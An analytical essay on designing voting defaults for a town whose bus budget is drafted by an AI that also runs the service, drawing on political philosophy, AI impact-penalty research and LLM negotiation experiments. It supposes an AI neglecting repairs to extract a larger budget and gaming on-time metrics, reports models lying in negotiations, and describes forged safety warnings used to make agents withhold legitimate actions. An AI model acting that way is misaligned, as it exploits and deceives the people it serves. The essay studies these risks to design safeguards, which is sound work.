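Wertheimer notes that if the law refuses to recognize an unfair agreement that helps both sides, the weaker side may lose the benefit. But he also notes that a ban on very unfair terms might lead the stronger side to propose fairer ones. That would probably work after the flood. An AI that wants a budget of $160 prefers $110 to the old $100, so it would still propose the repairs if the town allowed nothing above $110. A ban might not work for neglect, where the fair plan is the old budget with working buses. An AI that cares only about the size of the budget gains nothing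 by proposing that plan, so someone else would have to order the repairs.

The veto also protects the voter less than it did before the buses were neglected. It used to guarantee that she would lose nothing, but now she could lose up to 30 points even if she uses it.

A yes vote may also be good enough for one purpose but not another. Wertheimer borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a prisoner confesses because the police have threatened to beat him. A court may refuse to use the confession, while his accomplices still blame him for talking. Similarly, the town's vote might justify running the buses under the new plan this summer without being good evidence that residents want to spend $125.

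### A veto by Pettit's standards

Philip Pettit's theory is concerned more with who has power over whom than with any one proposal. Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives and they have no control over it, even if that person never interferes. He calls this domination. A kind master still dominates his slave, because he could stop being kind at any time. A state interferes with everyone through taxes and laws, but in *On the People's Terms* Pettit argues that it need not dominate its citizens if they share equally in control over those in power. As Roussin (2013) stresses in a French review of the book, Pettit values this control more than participation for its own sake. A town could vote on its buses every month without having this kind of control over them.

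In the chapter *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) writes that people control the state if their influence on it is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious" and pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. "Individualized" means roughly that everyone has an equal share, and giving each resident a vote comes close to that. "Unconditioned" means the influence doesn't depend on someone else's goodwill. A veto fails this condition when the AI that drafts a policy also runs the service, such as the buses, because residents can safely vote no only as long as the AI keeps the service running.

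Citizens' influence is efficacious only if it makes enough difference that they can regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will. Someone who wanted evening buses and lost a fair vote can see the result as bad luck, and so can someone whose taxes rise by $10 after a flood. A resident who pays $25 more because the AI skipped the brake repairs has good reason not to see the increase that way.

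The width of the acceptance set is a rough measure of how much control a veto gives. For the voter who wants $100, the set is $20 wide when the default is $90 and $80 wide when the default is $60. She can keep the budget within the set, but she can't push the budget toward $100.

Pettit relies on a whole system of elections, courts and other ways for citizens to contest decisions, not on a single vote. A town with a bad default might therefore still meet his standard if a court could order the repairs before the vote. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba questions whether the institutions Pettit recommends are enough to prevent domination by the state. Those institutions would be least useful to the bus town in June, when residents have to vote before any court is likely to rule.

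### When doing nothing does harm

In the late 2010s, AI researchers trying to stop programs from causing accidental damage had to choose baselines. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the reward when the program left the world different from some baseline, and compared several baselines in tiny simulated worlds.

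When the baseline was the *starting state*, the world as the program found it, the program often interfered. In a simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Switching to the *inaction* baseline, the world as it would be if the program had done nothing from the start, stopped this interference but caused another problem. In a simulation where a belt was carrying a vase toward destruction, the program earned its reward by lifting the vase off and then, under most versions of the penalty, put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the program, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a side effect.

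Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares acting with not acting at each moment. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, programs with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. Turner and colleagues calculated the penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* as

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

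Here *Q*ᵢ measures how well the program could go on to achieve goal *i*, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and the sum runs over a list of goals. The goals can be random, and in one test five were enough to prevent side effects.

If the AI's action is to do nothing, every term in the sum is zero. Turner and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, because the baseline "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty." It probably is one for a robot that carries boxes, since a robot that stands still seldom breaks anything, but buses break if nobody maintains them. Under this formula, an AI that skipped every inspection would receive no penalty, while one that repaired a bus would receive some, because a working bus makes new things possible and the formula counts changes in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only losses, which penalizes neither repairs nor neglect.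 An AI with a strong enough reward for running the buses would still repair them. But if its reward depended on winning a larger budget, the penalty would not discourage it from letting them decay.

Krakovna and colleagues recognized part of this problem. When a program is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so if that is the baseline, the program gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggested "following the road" as a better baseline, but said such a baseline would be hard to define for tasks in general. Judging an AI against doing nothing could also leave deliberate damage unpenalized. If the buses would have failed by summer without maintenance, the AI might get no penalty for selling their engines in the spring.

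The table shows what would count as harm by the bus AI under each baseline. It also includes a town where the AI never replaced the human manager and one where the AI does everything its job requires.

| Baseline | The AI damages the buses | The AI skips repairs it owes | A flood damages the buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Inaction from the start | Harm, unless the buses would have failed anyway | No harm | No harm |
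| Stepwise inaction | Harm, unless the buses would have failed anyway | No harm | No harm |
| Human manager still in charge | Harm | Harm, if the manager would have made the repairs | No harm |
| AI does its duties | Harm | Harm | No harm, unless its duties include flood repairs |

Comparing outcomes with the starting state catches neglect, but it also counts the flood against the AI. It would even give the AI a reason to obstruct residents who want to close an old bus line, just as the program kept the customer from the sushi.

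A baseline with a human in charge is closer to what the town needs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which measures an AI against the expected results of one that always hands the decision to a human. Its weakness is that the AI has to do only as well as the human would have. If the old manager skipped inspections, the AI could skip them too without falling below the baseline.

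Research has moved on from the simulated worlds, and many of today's AI agents are language models that use software tools, but the stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it partly because it doesn't penalize inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner's method to almost any way of scoring outcomes and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often the system breaks its limits. It still measures an action's impact against a fixed baseline action. If the baseline were to do nothing, the guarantees would not cover neglect.

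*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, comes closer to a baseline of duties. It defines a side effect partly by comparison with doing nothing or with a "contractually identified no-op," an action that the contract treats as doing nothing. The town's contract could presumably name the scheduled inspections as the no-op, and an AI that skipped them would then be causing a side effect.

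Neglect can occur even if the AI drafter has no aims of its own. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that false warnings in untrusted text could make AI agents hold back legitimate actions, and that instructions to put caution first could make this worse. In the town, a few fake safety notices might persuade the AI to keep postponing repairs. Checking where a warning came from helped in the tests, but forged warnings showed the limits of this check. The paper recommends that safety evaluations look for harmful inaction as well as harmful action.

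Duties make a better baseline than inaction for an AI that runs a service, but they can be hard to define. If prices rise and $100 no longer pays for every inspection, an AI that skips a few may be doing the best it can with the money. A list of duties that the council wrote before the flood might not assign anyone to dry out the engines. A human manager would probably ask the council, but an AI system might not. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on efforts to teach small language models which tool actions to avoid. None of the versions learned to ask when a task left it unclear which contact the user meant. Larger models may do better.

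## Default rules for a drafting AI, compared

A baseline helps a town judge, after the vote, whether its drafter wronged it. The town can also write the default in advance so that the drafter gains little by neglecting the buses. How strict that rule has to be depends partly on whether an AI would exploit a bad default at least as hard as some school boards did.

### How an AI drafter might differ from a school board

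One worry is that an AI will predict voters well enough to always ask for the most they would accept. Some recent tests suggest that models are not close to that. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used real survey records to simulate a South Korean citizens' panel that had considered whether to resume building the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. The simulated groups missed the real share in favor of resuming by 10 to 32 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Information about how the real debate ended might have skewed the models, so the researchers also tried a fictional plant name, but no model came more than two points closer.

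An error of 10 points is large for a drafter. Oregon's school boards in 1971 seem to have predicted their voters' preferences more accurately, although opinions on nuclear power may be harder to predict than votes on a school levy. An AI with a town's past votes and bus records would also have more information than survey answers alone provide.

Knowing what people want doesn't guarantee a better deal, either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over ten terms of a car sale, including price, color and warranty. Models given a ranked list of the other side's priorities understood it and brought it up early in their reasoning, but often used it to please the other side. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. These were open models from 2025, and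 haggling over ten terms is much harder than naming one number, so the same weakness may not protect a town voting on a single budget from an AI that knows what voters want.

Easy redrafting probably matters more. In the decay model, a drafter that loses something with every proposal waits for the service to deteriorate before writing the next one. An AI that can produce a plan in 20 minutes doesn't have that reason to wait. It can repair the network every year and ask for a little more each time, so residents get better buses while the amount rises to the same $160.

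A school board also runs its schools, so control over the service is not new. When Hillsboro's board decided to start the year without buses, everyone noticed. An AI that schedules every inspection in the network could let hundreds of small jobs slip, each for a plausible reason, and no single person would see the pattern.

The last difference is how much the drafter loses if the vote fails. In the example where the drafter had to guess how much the voter wanted, a default of zero led it to ask for a safe $160, because it would lose its whole budget if she rejected the proposal. An AI that didn't count a closure as a loss might ask for $200, which she would reject half the time. The company that operates the AI might mind a closure very much, but the town can't assume that the company's concern will affect the draft.

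### What language models do when the other side has a weak fallback

No experiment has asked a town to vote on an AI's plan with its bus service at stake. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test with current models, a trade between two companies' agents. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else has any use for the machine. The buyer then makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the buyer is in the drafter's position and the seller's default if it refuses is worth nothing.

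Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played both buyers and sellers. Buyers who learned that the seller had already adapted the machine offered at most $1,000. Sellers expected this, and without a contract none of them adapted the machine.

Yao and colleagues then changed the seller's contractual protection. Under one contract, the buyer could buy at $15,000 or not at all, and the seller adapted the machine in all 288 games. Under another, the buyer could let that option lapse and name a new price, and no seller adapted the machine. One seller explained, in thousands of dollars, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

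People behave differently from the models in this game. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, sellers invested in 67% of pairs under the contract that the buyer could reopen, compared with 42% with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz think people treat a contract price as a benchmark for what each side deserves, even when it doesn't bind anyone. The models gave that price no weight. Model sellers made the same choices, and model buyers still offered almost nothing, when the researchers didn't tell them to maximize profit.

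A town therefore shouldn't count on a drafting AI to settle for $125 out of fairness when the default would let it get $160. But the models played single games against each other, with clearly stated payoffs. A drafter that has to win a vote every May from people who remember the last vote might be more careful.

Models don't always push this hard. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports on ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The researchers told some proposers to be greedy, defined as keeping at least 70%. When both players had that instruction, GPT-5.2 kept only 47% to 48% on average. GPT-5.2 is older than the two models in the machine trade, but the games also differ. People are known to reject low offers in ultimatum games, and a model may have learned to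 expect that.

Older and smaller models often ignored the fallback. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers varied the alternative to a deal and the time pressure for one or both sides. With the house described in detail, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions, regardless of which side had the stronger position. Human negotiators playing the basic version settled in the middle of the range.

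In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5, a stronger model. In 68 sessions over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain from reaching a deal. In 40 sessions over a job offer with several terms, it took 46.2%, not significantly different from the students' share. Unlike the bus town's residents, who can only vote, the students could argue, make counteroffers and walk away to their own alternative.

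A drafter that misjudges what will pass can hurt its own side along with everyone else. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one language model represent three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose which single plan went to a vote, and one no vote gave every group its fallback payment. In one game the fallbacks were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan paying 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one paying 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Another plan would have paid the proposer 57 and both others more than their fallbacks.

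In 60 such games, the model Qwen3-Next-80B got a plan that helped everyone approved only 6 times. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it succeeded 31 times. In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose had asked for a plan that helped everyone, so being able to make requests helped that group very little. A town that lets residents send comments to its drafting AI would face the same problem.

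An earlier part of the same study compared voting rules with GPT-4.1 in all three roles. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than its fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group. Like the students in Bilbao, the models mostly formed the smallest majority that could pass a plan.

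Residents may also treat an AI drafter differently from a human one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people split 12 points in groups of three, where any two could close a deal. The screen labeled some players as AI, although all were people. In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the one labeled human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI. The gap was about as large when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person.

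If voters are equally grudging toward a plan they know an AI wrote, the AI's limit will be lower than a school board's. The experiment doesn't show that they are, because it measured what people offered to supposed AI players, not how they voted on an AI's offer. This possibility is a reason to tell residents who wrote the plan, which Porto Alegre's council member didn't do.

### Five defaults for the same town

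Suppose voters in the bus town last approved a budget of $90 per resident five years ago. The pivotal voter wants $100 and the AI wants $160. Since that vote, the AI has neglected the network so badly that she now likes it no better than one run on $40 per resident. Prices have risen 4% a year, and all amounts are in prices from the year of the vote.

For any default below $100, the most the voter will accept is $200 minus the default. The table also shows outcomes for a drafter that maximizes the budget, and for a reluctant voter who accepts a plan only if it leaves her at least 15 points better off than the default.

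| What follows a no vote | What the default is worth | Spending if the AI wants $160 | Spending if the AI wants the largest budget | Spending if the AI wants $160 and she is reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buses stop | $0 | $160 | $200 | $160 |
| Present conditions continue | $40 | $160 | $160 | $145 |
| The old budget continues, frozen | $74 | $126 | $126 | $111 |
| The old budget continues, indexed to prices | $90 | $110 | $110 | $90 |
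| The level citizens chose beforehand takes effect | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Under the rule that present conditions continue, the AI gets $160 per resident. It could have got only $110 if the network had stayed as good as it was on a $90 budget, so neglect has earned it $50. A closure rule gives it the same $160 without any neglect. The frozen budget costs residents $16 more than the indexed one even though nobody has misbehaved, because inflation has reduced what the $90 can buy by that much.

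The reluctant voter with an indexed budget ends up with $90. She needs a plan to leave her 15 points better off than the default, but the default is only 10 points from what she wants, so she would reject any plan, even one for $100.

The last rule needs a way for citizens to choose a level. The town could ask each resident to write down an amount and use the median. In an ordinary vote of this kind, nobody gains by lying. If the median is $100, a person who wants $150 can't raise it by writing a larger number. But here the median is only a default, and the AI proposes a budget afterwards. If all 4,999 residents who want more than $100 wrote down zero, the median would be the lowest honest answer, perhaps $20. The pivotal voter would then accept $160, which suits many of those who lied. The town can avoid this by making the median the budget itself and having the AI draft only how to spend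 it.

### Keeping the buses as good as the rule promises

Every figure in the table assumes that residents get what the rule specifies after a no vote. If the charter sets the default at $90 but the buses will keep running as they do now, the pivotal voter knows this and will still accept $160. So a default written in dollars must also require whoever runs the buses to keep them at the standard of the last approved plan until voters approve another.

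The duty takes away the AI's $50 gain from neglect only to the extent that someone can check compliance. If inspectors can't reliably notice a decline worth less than $10, the AI could let the service slip to $80 and get $120 approved. In general, each dollar of decline that escapes notice lets the AI get one more dollar approved, up to $160.

The duty also fails if there isn't enough money to carry it out. A frozen budget that now buys $74 of service can't pay for a $90 network, and an AI that skipped inspections could plausibly blame the shortfall. Enforcement is also slow, and a court order for repairs in October comes too late for a May vote. A reserve fund could help with both problems if the depot manager can spend it on repairs without asking the AI or the voters. The fund would also protect residents from ordinary wear, because someone other than the drafter could make repairs. But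 it amounts to a small tax without a vote, and someone has to keep the manager from spending it on other things.

The town could go further and let the AI write plans but not run the buses. The drafter then couldn't skip repairs or hide them. It would still gain from any decline that happened on its own, so the approved budget would stay at $160 unless the town also chose a better default. The people who run the service may have aims of their own, as some San Franciscans suspected of their police before the 2022 recall. And if the town hired two AI systems built on the same model, one to draft and one to run the depot, the two might still share the same aims.

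Callander and Martin note that seeing decay first is a different advantage from understanding the subject better. The first advantage disappears once everyone hears about the decay at the same time. The town could publish inspection results and breakdowns on the day the depot records them, which is much cheaper than hiring its own transport experts. Residents would still need somebody to explain the numbers.

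### Who states the default, and when

If the law guarantees a $90 network but most residents think a no vote means broken buses, the AI's $160 proposal still passes. Someone other than the drafter should therefore work out the default and print it on the ballot in concrete terms, such as which routes would run, how often, and what each household would pay.

Experiments with language models give a reason not to leave this to the AI. In the house negotiations, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. Zhu and colleagues used other language models to judge honesty and checked their judgments against human ratings. Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases pooled over three scenarios, and Grok 4 in about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied about half the time when negotiating only a price, and about a quarter of the time when negotiating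 several terms. The researchers suggest that arguments about price rely on claims nobody can check, such as costs, deadlines and competing quotes. A drafter's account of what will happen after a no vote is the same sort of claim. Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get a larger share.

Residents probably wouldn't notice by themselves if a weaker AI got them a worse outcome. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Some employees had a stronger model and others a weaker one. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, the employees rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06.

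An independent body can also get the default wrong. In New Hampshire, even a formula has left room for judgment. A default set a dollar too low helps a drafter who wants to spend more, just as one that has fallen a dollar behind through neglect does. The body would need its own access to the depot's records, because a calculation based on the AI's summary isn't independent. If its staff used the same AI for the arithmetic, they would want to check the result by hand.

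The town should also fix the default before the AI starts drafting. If the default is calculated after the plan is ready, the AI can choose details of the plan that change it. The default probably has to be binding too, since in the machine trade a price that the buyer could reopen did not protect the seller. A default might therefore give the town little protection if a clause let the AI ask for a new one "if circumstances change".

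If the town fixes the number early by measuring the network in January, an AI that knows this has a strong reason to neglect the network in December. Using a year before the AI took over avoids this, but the older the year, the less the number reflects what the town needs now.

### How often the AI may ask, and for how long it may draft

Because the AI can draft plans at almost no cost, it could put a new one on the ballot every month. In Oregon, many districts resubmitted the same budget that voters had just rejected and won, partly because different people voted. A limit on resubmission protects residents from being worn down by repeated votes.

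The right limit on attempts depends on what is on the ballot. If the drafter can move money between groups, three votes can be enough for it to get whatever it wants, as Ali and colleagues found in their study of repeated proposals. A town that allows its AI three attempts may therefore not be constraining it at all. One vote a year would be safer, and so would voting on one subject at a time.

The town could also make the AI announce its whole series of proposals in advance. In the economists' example, there are four possible policies, and the default is the one the drafter likes least. A drafter that can adapt each proposal to the last result gets its favorite policy in three votes, even though voters think ahead, while one that must commit to a fixed series gets only its second choice. On a question about a single number, though, being able to commit can help the drafter, because it can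 promise never to come back with a smaller request.

Under a strict limit on attempts, a sensible plan that loses by 20 votes on a rainy day has to wait a year. If the default is a closure, allowing only one vote makes the threat of closure worse, because residents can't reject one plan in May and expect a better one in June. A limit on attempts should come only with a default that people can live with for a year.

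The town could put a sunset clause on the AI's right to draft instead of on the bus service, so that the AI would lose its role if voters rejected its plan, but the buses would keep running. Suppose the default is the neglected $40 network, and a rejection means one more year of it, after which a new drafter restores the service at the $100 the pivotal voter wants. She loses 60 points once if she rejects the plan. If she accepts a four-year plan, she loses the amount above $100 in each of the four years, so she will refuse anything above $115. Without the clause, she would have accepted $160.

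This depends on the replacement. If it also wants $160 and faces a $40 default, as the next version of the same company's system might, the voter has gained nothing by waiting. An AI in its last year might also neglect the buses more, to win as much as possible before its mandate ends. A town could also create a shutdown default by accident. If it has let its human planners go, nobody can write a transport plan when the AI's mandate lapses, so voters must choose between renewing the AI and a shutdown. Avoiding this means keeping two or three planners on the payroll.

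### An AI that doesn't mind losing

All the rules so far treat the AI's aims as fixed. Its developers could try to change them instead. Researchers in AI safety use the word *corrigibility* for a willingness to let people correct an AI or switch it off, and one idea from that work is to make the AI indifferent to whether they do. For a drafter, this would mean giving the AI the same score after a no vote as it would have got from a yes. If *p* is the chance that a plan passes and *V* is the score for passing it, the AI expects

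*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *V* = *V*.

The AI's payoff no longer depends on *p*, the chance of passing. Neglecting the buses helps the AI only by raising *p*, so the AI no longer gains from neglect.

An AI that is indifferent to rejection also has no reason to be moderate. It proposes the plan with the highest *V*, whereas an AI that tries to avoid defeat asks for less when it isn't sure what voters will accept. If the indifferent AI proposes $160 and the default is an indexed $90, the pivotal voter rejects the plan and loses 10 points, as many as she would have lost with an approved budget of $110. But if it proposes $300 and the default is to stop the buses, she rejects the plan and the buses stop, so indifference is safe only when the default is safe. Scoring every plan equally would also remove the AI's incentive to seek a large budget, but the AI would then need another reason to write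 a good plan.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues analyzed schemes of this kind for off switches and found none that met all their conditions. One difficulty is that an AI that doesn't care whether people use the switch has no reason to keep it working. Similarly, a drafter that doesn't care how the vote turns out wouldn't try to rig it, but it also wouldn't warn anyone that the polling notices had gone to the wrong addresses.

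It is also hard to tell whether the training has worked. Leaving out an instruction to seek profit clearly isn't enough, since the models in the machine trade offered next to nothing with or without one. Adding an instruction may not do much either. In Anthropic's market, some employees told their agents to negotiate hard and others asked them to be nice, but neither style made a significant difference to the results once the company's researchers accounted for the sellers' asking prices.

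A model of how fairness spreads suggests that efforts directed at voters might improve fairness more than efforts directed at the drafter. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses the ultimatum game with separate populations of proposers and receivers, each of which can include AI agents that always act fairly. Fair AI receivers brought both populations to full fairness, but fair AI proposers did not make human receivers more insistent on it. This makes sense because a proposer who keeps meeting refusals has to change, while a receiver who keeps getting generous offers can stay as undemanding as before. Real towns are not populations of simulated players, but the result fits the rest of the evidence on defaults, in that what residents can reject without serious loss limits a drafter more reliably than its good intentions do.

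### Changing needs, floods and things nobody measures

The strongest rules in the table are also the most rigid. Suppose citizens fix the default at $100, and a new housing estate then makes the pivotal voter want $130. She now dislikes $100 as much as $160, so the AI can get $160 approved, and the best default in the table becomes one of the worst. If a factory closes instead and she wants only $80, the budget stays at $100 because the AI won't propose a cut. Indexing the default to prices doesn't help with either problem. Indexing it to passenger numbers would help somewhat, as would asking residents for a new figure every few years. Letting residents petition to put a cut on the ballot would deal with the second problem.

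An emergency can make a fixed default impossible to deliver. After the flood, $90 no longer buys the old service until someone spends $10 per resident on repairs. If the charter said that present conditions continue, and the flooded network was as bad as one run on $40, the AI could use the need for a $10 repair to win approval for a $160 budget. The council could instead have the power to restore the old service at cost, for one year, without a vote. The AI must not declare the emergency, because with the depot's records it could usually find some crisis to point to. An exception that the drafter can invoke has the same problem as the contract that the buyer could reopen.

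Maintenance logs leave out some of what makes a bus service good. An AI with a duty to run 95% of buses on time could meet it by padding the timetable, while the drivers get ruder and the shelters leak. The more closely the duty follows a few numbers, the more the AI gains by neglecting everything else. Passenger surveys would catch some of this, but Anthropic's employees were as content with worse deals as with better ones, and people who have put up with bad buses for years may have stopped expecting good ones. Unannounced rides by inspectors and comparisons with similar towns are harder for the AI to game. A town should still assume that it will miss part of the decline, and that the approved budget will drift above $110 as a result.

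The default need not depend on who caused a decline in service. The charter can promise the old service after a no vote whether the AI skipped the brake repairs or a flood ruined the engines. An audit or a lawsuit against the company that runs the AI can settle blame later, and can take years without affecting the May vote. To make those lawsuits winnable, the charter could require the company to show that it did the maintenance, since only the company has the records.

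The town would sometimes pay twice for repairs that the AI skipped, once when it skipped them and again to have them done, until it got its money back. It would also be guaranteeing the old service without knowing what that would cost. If fuel and wages rose so much that the old $90 network cost $130 to run, a no vote would commit residents to $130 that nobody had approved, and at that price the pivotal voter might prefer fewer buses. The charter could guarantee the old service only up to a cost ceiling that voters set in advance. Above that ceiling, someone other than the AI should choose which routes to cut, because the AI would gain most by first cutting the routes people would miss.
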